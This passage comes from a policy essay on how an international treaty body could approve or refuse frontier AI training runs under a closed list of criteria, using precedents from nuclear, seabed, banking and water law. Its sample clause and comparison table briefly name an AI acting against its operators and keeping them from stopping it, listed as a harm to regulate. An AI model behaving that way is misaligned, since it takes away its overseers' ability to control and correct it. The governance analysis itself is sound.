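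Expertise is another constraint. Belfield expected in 2024 that international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, which a small specialist body could manage. But even the safety questions are hard to answer. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test can significantly change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A body that also judged unemployment would need economists to predict, before the model existed, how thousands of employers would use it. The body could then block a training run based on predictions much less reliable than the safety tests.

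The last reason to keep the international list narrow is that voters can remove only their own government when they dislike a decision. Altman told the Security Council that democratic processes and accountable governments should shape the most important decisions about AI, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. Suppose one country chooses rapid automation with generous unemployment pay, and another chooses to protect existing jobs. Under a wide international list, officials from the second country could help block the first country's choice, and the first country's voters could not remove them.

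Democratic principles also support having some international list, because people outside the home state can't vote there either. Bengio told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all." That principle is most persuasive where a foreign decision could kill people whose own government can't protect them, and less so where their government still has choices of its own.

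### Jobs and concentrated power also cross borders

Cass-Beggs and colleagues list mass job loss and widening inequality among global risks. Suppose a country earns much of its foreign income from call centres, and its customers abroad switch to an AI service based in the United States. The country can ban the service at home, but that won't bring those customers back, so job losses can be an international matter as well as a domestic one.

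Refusing the training run is a poor remedy for job losses. As with consumer protection, it would also stop useful products, and another model might take the same jobs a few months later. Redistributing money fits the problem better. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest taxing AI income and redistributing it across borders. They also cite the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donate all profits above a very high level, such as one percent of global economic output. They expect people to accept such commitments more readily before the gains arrive.

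This reply works only if somebody pays. A promise to share future profits is weaker protection than a veto, and the country with the call centres would be right to ask for something firmer, such as binding payments in the treaty. But the list exists to stop harms that nobody could correct later, and governments can still compensate people for lost income after a model is in use.

Concentration of power is a harder objection because it could be catastrophic and permanent. A government or company with much better AI than anyone else might entrench itself so firmly that nobody could remove it. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the centralisation of power among the most persistent catastrophic risks. If a list of catastrophes omits this one, its drafter should admit the gap.

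Concentration of power is hard to turn into a test for a particular training run. Nearly every frontier model gives its owner more power, so the United States and China could each object to all of the other's runs on this ground. Refusing runs could also concentrate power further by protecting the developers already in the lead.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and proposed greater use of open-source tools. A body that judged concentration of AI power would have to weigh that remedy against the danger of releasing the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon. It would be setting industrial policy as well as judging safety.

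A catastrophe list already covers part of the danger. Its question about offensive cyber capability, for example, would apply to a model that a government could use to disable its neighbours' power grids. Competition authorities can deal with market dominance, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues include concentration among the subjects of possible protocols.

An international veto would probably do little to stop a government that uses AI to make itself irremovable at home without attacking anyone abroad. The same government would hold the national key and have every reason to ignore the international refusal.

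### Some states would gain little from a safety-only body

A body that only prevents catastrophes would offer no visible benefit in an ordinary year to countries without a frontier developer. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes AI as a technology that a few develop and many receive. Balakrishnan similarly argued that a durable international approach must give every state a meaningful stake.

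These countries also have an alternative. Ten African and twelve Asian countries were among the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Their signatures don't show that they would reject a safety body, but a safety body that offered them nothing would have to compete with an organization that promises cooperation.

Part of the reply is that safety is a real benefit to countries without their own AI developers. A country with few hospitals has more to lose from an epidemic than a rich one, and it now has no say over a training run that might contribute to an epidemic. A vote in the international body would give it some influence over the worst risks.

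The treaty can also offer practical benefits without making them grounds for refusing approval. Under Belfield's plan, states that meet the safeguards would gain access to advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff, and that it or another organisation could share safe AI technologies.

If benefit sharing were a review criterion, a state could hold up a safe training run until the developer offered it cheap access to the model. Other states would learn to do the same, and developers would come to treat objections as bargaining tactics. They might then not take an objection seriously when it was really about safety.

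Countries without developers still have reason to worry that the promised benefits will never arrive once the safety rules are in place. The drafter can reduce that risk by putting the benefits and the rules in one treaty that brings both into effect on the same day. A state that received none of the promised chips or technical help could then complain of a breach, which it could not do if the promise were only a political declaration.

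### Smaller harms can add up

A catastrophe threshold excludes serious but smaller harms. Oweke gives the example of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because developers trained them on data from high-income countries. Another is the use of AI in European asylum systems, where an error could send someone back to persecution.

Suppose a treaty set its threshold at 100,000 deaths, and a diagnostic model caused 500 avoidable deaths a year in each of 50 countries. The deaths would total 25,000 a year and reach the threshold after four years, though no single country would have seen anything that looked like a catastrophe.

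However, these deaths would occur over several years, giving health authorities time to require tests on local patients or withdraw the system. A shared incident register would help them notice that other countries had the same problem. Oweke observes that, for most governments, accountability and oversight become most pressing when a system is deployed.

The objection has more force when the small quantity is the chance of a catastrophe. If each of 20 training runs carried an independent one percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). A body that considered each run separately might approve all 20 because one percent seemed tolerable. It should therefore be able to consider how much risk earlier approvals have created. This changes how the body measures catastrophic risk without adding a subject to the list.

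### Narrow mandates can grow

A government might accept a narrow list that the international body later widens. International law offers some protection against this, as the International Court of Justice explained in its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons in Armed Conflict*.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its legal obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. Under the UN Charter, a specialised agency such as the WHO may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court declined to answer by eleven votes to three.

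The Court relied on the principle of speciality, which holds that an international organisation has only the powers its member states gave it for particular purposes. It also recognised implied powers, which the founding treaty doesn't mention but the organisation needs to do its job. The WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and help countries prepare for them. But those effects would be the same whether or not the use was lawful, so the WHO didn't need a ruling on legality to do its work. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose responsibilities are much wider.

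By the same reasoning, an AI body could probably require developers to keep records of a training run even if its treaty didn't mention records, because it could hardly review the run without them. It would have more trouble claiming the power to refuse a run because it might cause unemployment. Mass unemployment might lead to unrest, and unrest to war, but that connection to the body's purpose wouldn't justify the power unless the body needed it to perform its functions.

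The opinion gives a home state limited protection. It concerned an agency's right to ask the Court a question, which is very different from a power to license technology, and advisory opinions aren't binding. The Court could rule because the WHO had asked it to, whereas a state in dispute with an AI body would need a legal way to bring its case to a tribunal. The wording of the AI body's treaty would also matter. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the Court checked whether any of them dealt with legality. If a treaty told a body only to "prevent catastrophic outcomes", a judge would have much less text to use in deciding what the body could do.

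Speciality also does not stop member states from widening a mandate. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the bodies on which Trager and colleagues base their proposal, expanded this way. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, when drug profits were the main concern. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, its members added the financing of terrorism. In 2012 they extended its standards to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The FATF worked under fixed-term mandates until 2019, when ministers made its mandate open-ended.

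Governments, not the FATF's officials, expanded its powers, and many had good reasons for supporting each addition. But only about 40 members set the standards, while more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to following them. Most of the governments that now apply the terrorism rules had no vote of their own when the FATF adopted them. An AI body could expand just as quickly after a shock, such as a sudden wave of layoffs, and a home state could become subject to a criterion it never accepted.

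Some AI proposals make it easy from the start to expand the international list. Bayer excludes privacy and bias at first to win consent, but suggests that IAIGO could later develop branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. A cautious government might not mind if those branches only gave advice, but if they could add grounds for removing a developer from the register, the international review would cover more than the government had understood when it joined.

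*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give its agency much more discretion. The agency could elaborate and modify the scope of "dangerous AI activities" through its own activities. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's head could immediately change the computation thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research.

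Such a change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would have 15 members, each with one vote. If they couldn't reach consensus, they would decide by a majority of those present and voting. With only the minimum ten members present, six votes could keep a change in force, even if the United States and China both objected.

It makes sense to allow some quick changes, because computation thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve and a treaty amendment could take too long. But lowering a threshold only changes how the body finds models that carry a listed risk, while adding unemployment to the list gives it a new reason to refuse models. The treaty could let the body change a threshold for 30 days while governments consider it, and require every home state to ratify any new reason for refusal.

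## Write the international criteria as a closed list

A closed list has to specify how dangerous a model must be for the international body to refuse a run, how sure the body must be of that danger, and what happens if it finds nothing wrong. If the treaty only names subjects such as "biological weapons", the grounds for refusal could be loose enough to cover anything, and requiring every home state to ratify new grounds would achieve little.

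A workable clause has six parts.

- Named harms: the clause states each harm and how the model could cause it. This stops the body from drifting from weapons to unemployment.
- A threshold: the harm has to reach a stated size. Without one, the body could refuse a model because it might help with a single poisoning.
- A causal link to the run: the planned model has to add to the danger. Otherwise the body could refuse a run because epidemics are already likely, or because it dislikes the developer's other products.
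- A standard of evidence: the clause states how strong the evidence must be. This prevents refusals based on suspicion, and lets developers know what they have to answer.
- A ban on other grounds: without it, the body could treat the named harms as examples and add more.
- A duty to approve: if no listed ground applies, the body must approve the run. Without this duty it could simply never decide, which would stop the run without giving a reason that anyone could challenge.

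The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency contains a good example of a ban on grounds outside the list, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a good example of a duty to approve.

### How the IAEA approves reactor designs

Article XII.A.1 of the IAEA's Statute lets the Agency examine the design of specialised equipment and facilities, including nuclear reactors, and approve it "only" against three criteria. The design must not further any military purpose, must comply with applicable health and safety standards, and must permit effective safeguards (the records and inspections that help the Agency detect military use of nuclear material). A reviewer who thinks the reactor is a waste of money can't object to the design for that reason.

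The article applies to Agency projects, in which a member asks for help with materials, equipment or finance, and to other arrangements where the parties ask the Agency to apply safeguards. A state that builds a reactor without requesting Agency help or safeguards doesn't need this approval.

Article XI of the same Statute is much looser. Before approving a project, the Agency's Board of Governors must consider its usefulness, its funding, the fair distribution of the Agency's resources, the needs of poorer regions and "such other matters as may be relevant". This breadth makes sense because the Agency is deciding who receives scarce help, and a donor can reasonably consider almost anything. Article XII is the better model for an AI body, which would be stopping a company from using its own money and computers.

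The Agency's power came from supplying nuclear material, as an early project shows. In 1959 Canada gave the Agency about three tonnes of natural uranium, which the Agency sold to Japan at $35.50 a kilogram for JRR-3, a ten-megawatt research reactor. The agreement, in the IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959), applied the Article XII.A safeguards to the project, including those on health and safety. Japan also agreed not to change the safety measures it had submitted unless it first told the Agency and the Agency did not object. Under the Statute, the Agency could withdraw the materials if a state broke the rules and did not correct the violation.

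Six years later the Board provisionally approved a revised system with a narrower design review. Under the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), the review had the "sole purpose" of checking that a facility would permit effective safeguards, so it no longer covered the other two of the Statute's three viewpoints. The Agency could require only the minimum information it needed for that check, and it needed an explicit Board decision before asking a state to stop building or operating a facility. These rules bound a state only if its own safeguards agreement included them.

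It is unclear how often the Agency used Article XII.A.1 to approve or refuse a design. *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (Mayhew, 2024) explains that the Agency today encourages designers of small modular reactors to plan for safeguards from the start but can't require it. Some designers approach the Agency, often hoping for a "seal of approval" that would help them sell the reactor. Article XII.A.1 is therefore useful to a drafter mainly for its wording. It provides little evidence about how a closed list would work when an approver wants to stop a project that the applicant could finish without the approver's help.

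### How seabed mining divides two approvals

Seabed mining is closer to dual-key approval. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) combines the original 1982 rules with a 1994 agreement that changed many of them.

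A company that wants to mine there needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it has. If another state or its nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The company also needs the Authority to approve its plan of work, which then becomes a contract. The Authority checks the company's finances, technical ability and record under earlier contracts, and it checks whether the plan follows the rules. The sponsoring state must use its own laws to make sure the company keeps to the contract and the Convention.

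Annex III, Article 6 requires the Authority to approve a plan that conforms to the rules, with three exceptions.

- Another approved plan, or an earlier application still awaiting a decision, covers some or all of the same area.
- The Authority has closed some or all of the area to mining because "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm to the marine environment".
- The sponsoring state already holds too much of the seabed. One limit is 30 percent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the proposed site, or 120,000 square kilometres.

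The Authority can apply the first and last exceptions with little more than a map and some arithmetic, and the second depends on a decision about the area rather than the applicant. None of them lets the Authority refuse a plan because its members dislike the sponsoring state. The Authority may waive the size limit if it finds that approval would not let one state monopolise mining.

However, the duty covers only plans that comply with the Authority's own regulations, so the Authority can make approval harder by writing new ones. The requirements must be uniform and non-discriminatory, but the Authority can still make them stricter for everyone. An AI treaty with a closed list could have the same gap if it lets the international body refuse any run that breaks "its regulations". The body could then add a regulation on job losses and refuse runs that break it.

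The voting rules also favour approval. A commission of technical experts examines each plan. If it recommends approval, the Authority's Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states, reject it. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Disputes over a rejection go to the Convention's settlement procedures.

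An AI treaty should not copy the automatic approval. The Council can issue emergency orders to suspend mining, and minerals left on the seabed will still be there next year. But a training run could produce a model that someone steals before the AI body finishes its review. If the body misses its deadline, the developer could instead ask a tribunal to order a decision within, say, ten days. That would discourage delay without letting a dangerous run go ahead just because the body missed its deadline.

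### What sponsoring states must do

The Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an advisory opinion on the duties of sponsoring states. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) confirmed that no state has to sponsor a company, even one of its own nationality. The Authority must approve a conforming plan, but a state may decline to sponsor it, so the state has much more freedom to refuse. A drafter would want this arrangement if the home state is to have a wide list of criteria and the international body a narrow one.

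A state that sponsors a company must make its best efforts to ensure that the company follows the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will. The Chamber called this an obligation of due diligence. The state has to pass laws and enforce them, and more dangerous activities require more care. A private agreement between the state and the company isn't enough, partly because outsiders would find it hard to verify.

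Under the opinion, a sponsoring state must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is incomplete. Closing an area to mining requires substantial evidence, a higher standard. An AI treaty could similarly require the home state to monitor a run more closely when there are plausible signs of danger, but require the international body to have substantial evidence before refusing it.

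### A duty to approve needs finished rules

The seabed regime also shows how a duty to approve can go wrong. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose national intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the mining plan based on the Convention and any provisional rules.

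Nauru used this provision, and the two years ended on 9 July 2023. Nauru (2023) argued that if the regulations weren't ready by then, the Council would still have to consider and provisionally approve a pending plan. The regulations remain unfinished, and the International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026), a February draft, still brackets competing wording, including in the title of the rule on protecting human remains and cultural heritage. If Nauru is right, the Authority could have to approve a mine before its members have agreed what a mine must do to protect the seabed.

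A similar deadline would be riskier in AI because tests for dangerous capabilities become outdated quickly. The duty to approve should apply only when the body has a working test for each listed harm. But opponents of AI development could then block every run by refusing to agree on tests. The drafter can prevent this by putting a first set of tests in an annex that governments ratify with the treaty, and by keeping each test in force until the body replaces it.

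### How current rules define AI catastrophe

Existing AI rules contain definitions of severe risk that a drafter could borrow. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is the most influential American example and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

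California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of model behaviour. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries in its RAISE Act, but later amendments matched the definition to California's.

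The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks and sets no threshold for deaths. Anthropic published a proposal for a US law in June 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes four risks for which independent testers would have to examine models above a computation threshold. The government could then block a model's deployment only because of those four risks.

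| Rule | Named harms | Threshold | Can the list grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Only through a change in the law |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In line with SB 53 | In line with SB 53 | Only through a change in the law |
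| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No number of deaths or losses | Yes, because companies must also look for other systemic risks |
| Anthropic's proposal | Cybersecurity; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that could accelerate the other three | "Unacceptable risks" | No, the blocking power covers only these four |

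Drafters shouldn't copy California's figure into the criteria for an international veto. SB 53 uses its definition mainly to decide what companies must assess and report, so a low threshold gives them some extra work. Under a treaty, the same threshold could let foreign governments stop a training run because it might lead to an accident no deadlier than a train crash.

The EU's open list also makes sense for its purpose, because a company that knows its own model well should look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of. But harmful manipulation would be a risky ground for an international veto, because a government could apply the term to a model that helps people criticise that government.

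Anthropic's proposal is the closest to a closed list, and Amodei also calls for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The proposal's weakness is its threshold, because an official who wanted to block a model couldn't cite unemployment but could declare a very small cyber risk "unacceptable". The proposal also deals with finished models, which testers can examine directly, so it avoids the problem of judging a model before training.

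### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration. Its wording comes from no existing treaty, and its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. The Body may refuse a training run, or attach conditions to it, only if substantial evidence shows at least a one-in-ten chance that the model would reach the danger line in Annex A for one of these harms:
>    - (a) giving serious help to someone making or releasing a biological or chemical weapon;
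>    - (b) carrying out a cyberattack on essential services, or giving serious help with one;
>    - (c) acting against its operators' instructions and keeping them from stopping it;
>    - (d) speeding up AI research so much that developers would build models capable of (a), (b) or (c) before anyone could test them.
> 2. Annex A sets a test and a danger line for each harm. The danger line is the result at which a model could foreseeably contribute to 10,000 or more deaths outside the home state, in one event or a linked series of events.
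> 3. Help that people can already get from public sources other than AI models does not count.
> 4. The Body may not refuse a run, or attach conditions to it, on any other ground. Every condition must reduce the danger that justified it. The Body may update the tests and danger lines in Annex A, but may not add to the harms in paragraph 1.
> 5. If the application contains the evidence listed in Annex B and paragraph 1 gives no ground for refusal, the Body shall approve the run within 60 days.
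> 6. The developer shall test the model during training at the points listed in Annex B. The Body may review its decision under paragraph 1 if the results change the forecast.

The four harms are the ones that passed the earlier sorting tests. The clause leaves out theft of model weights, which needs a rule of its own. Paragraph 1(d) follows Anthropic's proposal in treating automated research as dangerous because it could bring other harms closer. This keeps the body from refusing a run merely because it would give the developer a commercial lead.

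Paragraph 3 supplies part of the causal link and adapts an exception in SB 53 for information that is publicly available from sources other than AI models. Excluding AI models matters because, if help from other models also counted as already available, one careless release would make it harder to refuse any later model with the same dangerous ability.

Without the rule on conditions in paragraph 4, the body could find a small biological risk and then demand that the developer share its profits in return for approval.

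### Two runs on either side of the line

Suppose Annex A's test for biological weapons has 100 tasks and the danger line is a score of 60. Independent forecasters estimate the new model's score from how the developer's earlier models performed and how much computation the new run would use. Assume their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points.

They expect the first model to score 54. That is 1.2 standard deviations below the line ((60 − 54) ÷ 5), so the model has an 11.5 percent chance of reaching it. The body may refuse the run or approve it on condition that the developer removes certain virology papers from the training data.

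The second model's expected score is 53, which is 1.4 standard deviations below the line. The model has an 8.1 percent chance of reaching the line, so the international body must approve the run unless another listed harm applies. The home state can still refuse the run under its own, wider list.

These percentages are the chance that the model will be capable enough to cross the line. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because someone would also have to get past the developer's safeguards and use the model to make a weapon.

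Under any threshold, a single point will decide some results, which may seem arbitrary. Paragraph 6 makes the threshold less final. If a test halfway through training raised the second model's expected score to 57 and cut the standard deviation to three points, the chance of reaching 60 would rise to about 16 percent. The body could then stop the run or attach a condition.

The decision also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecasters' standard deviation for the second model had been ten points instead of five, its chance of reaching the line would have been 24 percent, and the body could have refused it at the start. Developers would therefore have a reason to provide good data. But a hostile reviewer might exaggerate the uncertainty to get a model refused, so the forecasters should be independent of both the developer and the member states.

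### A threshold nobody can measure before training

A simpler clause might let the body refuse any model that "could cause 10,000 deaths", but no test can measure that before the model exists. The body could rarely refuse a run if it had to prove the danger, and developers would rarely get approval if they had to prove that their models were safe. Most decisions would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof, and hardly at all on the differences between models.

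A limit on computation avoids this problem because developers know roughly how much they plan to use. But computation is only a rough proxy, so the treaty can use it to determine which developers must apply, and base approval on test forecasts. Anthropic's proposal makes a similar division for finished models.

The danger line in the sample clause removes only part of the difficulty. Scientists would still have to judge what test score corresponds to 10,000 possible deaths, and they can't check the answer by experiment. But they would make that judgement once, for all applicants, before they knew whose application it would affect. If reviewers made the judgement separately for each run, they could set a lower line for a rival's model than for an ally's.

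### A catch-all such as "other serious risks"

Suppose a cautious negotiator adds "(e) other serious risks" to the four harms in paragraph 1. Mass unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor countries are both serious risks, so the body could cite either one. The ban on other grounds in paragraph 4 would then exclude nothing.

Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. A tribunal might therefore decide that unemployment is too different from a biological weapon to count. But the ruling would come only after the refusal, perhaps months later, when the developer's rivals had already trained their own models.

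The best argument for a catch-all is that nobody can list every future danger. Amodei expects biological risks, and then risks from AI systems acting on their own, to follow the cyber risks that recent models have already shown. All of these are on the sample list, but the next danger might not be. If the treaty took five years to amend, the international body could see a catastrophe developing and have no power to stop it.

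Dual-key approval offers a partial answer. The international body could have a duty to warn the home state about any serious danger it finds, listed or not, and the home state could then refuse the run on its own grounds. This would work if the home state hadn't noticed the danger, but not if it knew and wanted the model anyway.

For that case, the treaty could let a large majority of member states pause a run for 30 days while the home states decide whether to add the new harm to the list. Even a short pause on an unlisted ground is a limited veto, so the treaty should allow only one per run. Otherwise member states could renew the pause every month and stop the run without adding anything to the list.

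## Check whether narrow criteria prevent pretextual denials

A pretextual denial cites a permitted ground to hide a motive that the treaty doesn't allow. Suppose some officials on the international body want to slow down a rival country's leading developer. They can't give that as the reason, but one permitted ground is enough for a refusal, so they search the list for one that will survive a challenge from the developer.

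### More criteria give more cover

Let n be the number of criteria, and p the chance that each criterion would give officials a usable pretext for denial in a particular case. If the criteria are independent, the chance that none of them gives a pretext is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| List | n | p | Chance of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vague criteria | 10 | 0.2 | 89% |
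| Three vague criteria | 3 | 0.2 | 49% |
| Ten sharp criteria | 10 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Three sharp criteria | 3 | 0.05 | 14% |

The values of p are invented, and nobody has measured them for any real approver. Still, the arithmetic shows that a short list of criteria isn't enough to prevent pretextual denials, because three vague criteria make them easier than ten precise ones do.

Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of a shorter list, because officials who can exaggerate a biological risk can probably exaggerate a cyber risk in the same application. In the extreme case, where either every criterion offers a pretext for denial or none does, the chance of a pretext is 20% whether there are ten vague criteria or one. Shortening the list then doesn't reduce that chance, but sharpening the criteria still cuts it to 5%.

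The value of p also depends on who hears the challenge. Every criterion is easier to abuse if the tribunal accepts any plausible explanation for a denial. If the developer can't appeal, p is close to 1 and the wording of the criteria hardly matters.

### How Italy's central bank obstructed a takeover

In 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO tried to buy Banca Antonveneta, an Italian bank. A smaller Italian bank, Banca Popolare di Lodi, wanted it too. Buyers of large stakes needed the Bank of Italy's permission, and Italian regulators had a long record of shielding banks from foreign buyers, according to Holtaway in *Bank of Italy frustrates ABN's takeover*.

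In April the central bank told ABN AMRO that it could not raise its stake above 20 percent. European Voice (2005) reported that the central bank let ABN AMRO buy more after the European Commission's competition officials demanded an explanation. The governor, Antonio Fazio, reportedly had close links with the head of the rival bidder. In July, leaked wiretaps strengthened the suspicion that he favoured that bidder (Expatica, 2005).

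Fazio had broad grounds to choose from. His report to ministers that August, *Update on the change in the control structure* (Fazio, 2005), described controls on bank ownership as serving sound management and the "stability, efficiency and competitiveness" of the financial system. A supervisor could argue that almost any takeover threatens one of these. The Bank of Italy said it had treated both bidders fairly, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Italy claims impartiality over Antonveneta*.

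EU law already prohibited supervisors from rejecting a buyer because of nationality, the motive that critics suspected. Agence Europe's *Charlie McCreevy stresses that nationality is no stumbling block to taking control* reports that McCreevy, the commissioner for the internal market, said a buyer's nationality could not be one of the prudential criteria. But a supervisor who dislikes foreign buyers can cite efficiency instead if the law allows it. Banning improper motives in an AI treaty would have the same weakness, so the drafter has to narrow the legitimate-sounding reasons that could hide them.

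ABN AMRO won in September and Fazio resigned in December. Phone recordings and pressure from Brussels played a large part in both outcomes, and few developers could count on similar help against a treaty body.

### Five criteria and a fixed period

An ECB legal paper links the EU's next step to the difficulties that foreign banks had met in Italy in 2005 and in Poland in 2006. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2007/44/EC* (2007), financial supervisors had to judge the buyer of a large stake against five criteria:

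- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation and experience of the people who would run the business
- the buyer's financial soundness
- whether the business could keep complying with supervisory rules
- whether there were reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, or a greater risk of either.

Supervisors could refuse only if they had reasonable grounds under these criteria or if the buyer's information was incomplete. They could not examine "the economic needs of the market", which ruled out many arguments about efficiency and competitiveness. Governments could not add stricter requirements.

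The directive also limited delay. A supervisor had 60 working days to review a purchase and could pause the review once, usually for no more than 20 working days, to ask for missing information. It had to give written reasons for a refusal, and if it did not oppose the purchase in time, the purchase counted as approved. An AI body could copy the single pause but shouldn't copy the automatic approval, for the same reason that it shouldn't copy the seabed regime's.

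Supervisors still had some discretion, because reputation is a matter of judgement. The directive's preamble says that a supervisor must establish whether its doubts about a buyer's integrity and competence are founded, but a supervisor who wanted to keep a buyer out would probably have started with the buyer's reputation.

It is hard to tell how much difference the five criteria made. The Commission closed its case against Italy in January 2007, before the directive existed, because Italy had brought its law into line with EU law, as Agence Europe's *Commission closes infringement procedure in “Fazio” affair* (2007) reports. The Bank of Italy began applying parts of the directive through a notice in May 2009. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the final decision on large stakes in euro-area banks, so any improvement after that could be due to the ECB's new role as much as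 to the criteria.

Governments that disliked a takeover turned to other laws. In 2025 the ECB cleared a bid by UniCredit for another Italian bank, Banco BPM. Italy's government then used its powers to protect strategic companies to impose conditions, including that UniCredit leave Russia within months, and UniCredit withdrew. The same year, Spain cleared BBVA's bid for Banco Sabadell only on condition that the two banks stay separate for at least three years. Unlike in the Antonveneta case, both bidders were domestic, but each government intervened under a much longer list of criteria than the short one the supervisor had used to approve the bid.

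A closed list in an AI treaty could divert pressure in the same way. A state that can't get the international body to refuse a rival's training run might stop selling chips to that rival, or ban the finished model at home. Those measures could do serious damage, but the state would have to take them in its own name, and other governments could respond.

### State vetoes over federal projects

Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act is a closer comparison because it gives a second approver a veto on a narrow subject. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2026), a ruling by the federal Third Circuit appeals court, explains how this works for gas pipelines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether the public needs the pipeline, but the company must also get a certificate from each state where the project may discharge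 something into federally protected waters. To issue the certificate, the state must determine that the discharge will comply with water-quality standards.

FERC reviews a project broadly, as the home country does in AI approval, while the U.S. state reviews it narrowly, as the international body does. In both cases, the second approver may bear the harm of a project that mainly benefits people elsewhere.

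In 2017, Washington State refused a certificate for the Millennium coal terminal, a proposed port on the Columbia River that would have exported up to 44 million tonnes of coal a year. Its Department of Ecology openly cited nine kinds of unavoidable harm, including train traffic, noise and air pollution, and relied on a state environmental law that allowed it to consider them. Montana and Wyoming, which mine coal, still accused Washington of discriminating against their product. The US Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 2021.

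A closed list of criteria limited to water would have prevented the department from citing trains and noise as reasons for denial. However, the department had also found that the company hadn't shown it would meet water-quality standards. It might have refused the terminal on that ground alone, and the dispute over coal would have continued through arguments about wastewater.

### Missing information works as an extra criterion

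In 2016, New York refused a certificate for the Constitution pipeline, which would have run about 125 miles from Pennsylvania into New York and crossed some 250 streams there. The state said the developer, Williams, had not supplied information proving that the project would not harm water quality, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2017.

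The pipeline's supporters thought New York was really objecting to natural gas. The state's stated reason, that it lacked details, was sensible, since a regulator can't assess hundreds of stream crossings without them. But an official who had already decided to refuse could easily give the same reason, because a regulator can always ask for more details.

Delay was another way to block the project. Federal law gives a state up to one year to act, but applicants often withdrew and resubmitted their requests, which restarted the one-year period. FERC decided in 2019 that New York had lost its power to rule on Constitution and, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, confirmed this in December. Williams cancelled the pipeline in 2020 anyway. It revived the project in 2025, and New York was still opposing it in October 2026 (King 2026, *The Trump administration wants to revive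 the Constitution Pipeline*).

Every closed list of review criteria has an unwritten criterion, which is whether the application is complete. In the sample clause for an AI treaty, the 60-day limit applies only if the application contains the evidence listed in Annex B. Officials looking for a pretext could keep finding gaps in that evidence and never have to argue that the model is dangerous.

The drafter can make that harder by having Annex B list each document and test result that the body may require. The body would have ten days to identify anything missing and could pause the deadline only once afterwards. If the developer then supplied the listed evidence, the body would have to decide on it. Reviewers could still ask follow-up questions, but waiting for the answers wouldn't extend the deadline.

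### Three federal rules in six years

Since 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued three rules on what states may consider under section 401.

| Rule | What a state may consider |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Whether the discharge itself meets water-quality requirements, which excludes matters such as air quality |
| 2023 | The effects of the whole activity on water quality |
| 2026 | Whether the discharge itself meets water-quality requirements |

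The Trump administration wrote the first and third, and the Biden administration wrote the second. EPA (2026) announced the latest rule on 2 December, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that some states had "weaponized" certification to block projects for reasons unrelated to water. The rule takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026). A group of state attorneys general had opposed the proposal in comments published by the California Attorney General, citing Congress's policy of protecting the states' primary responsibilities.

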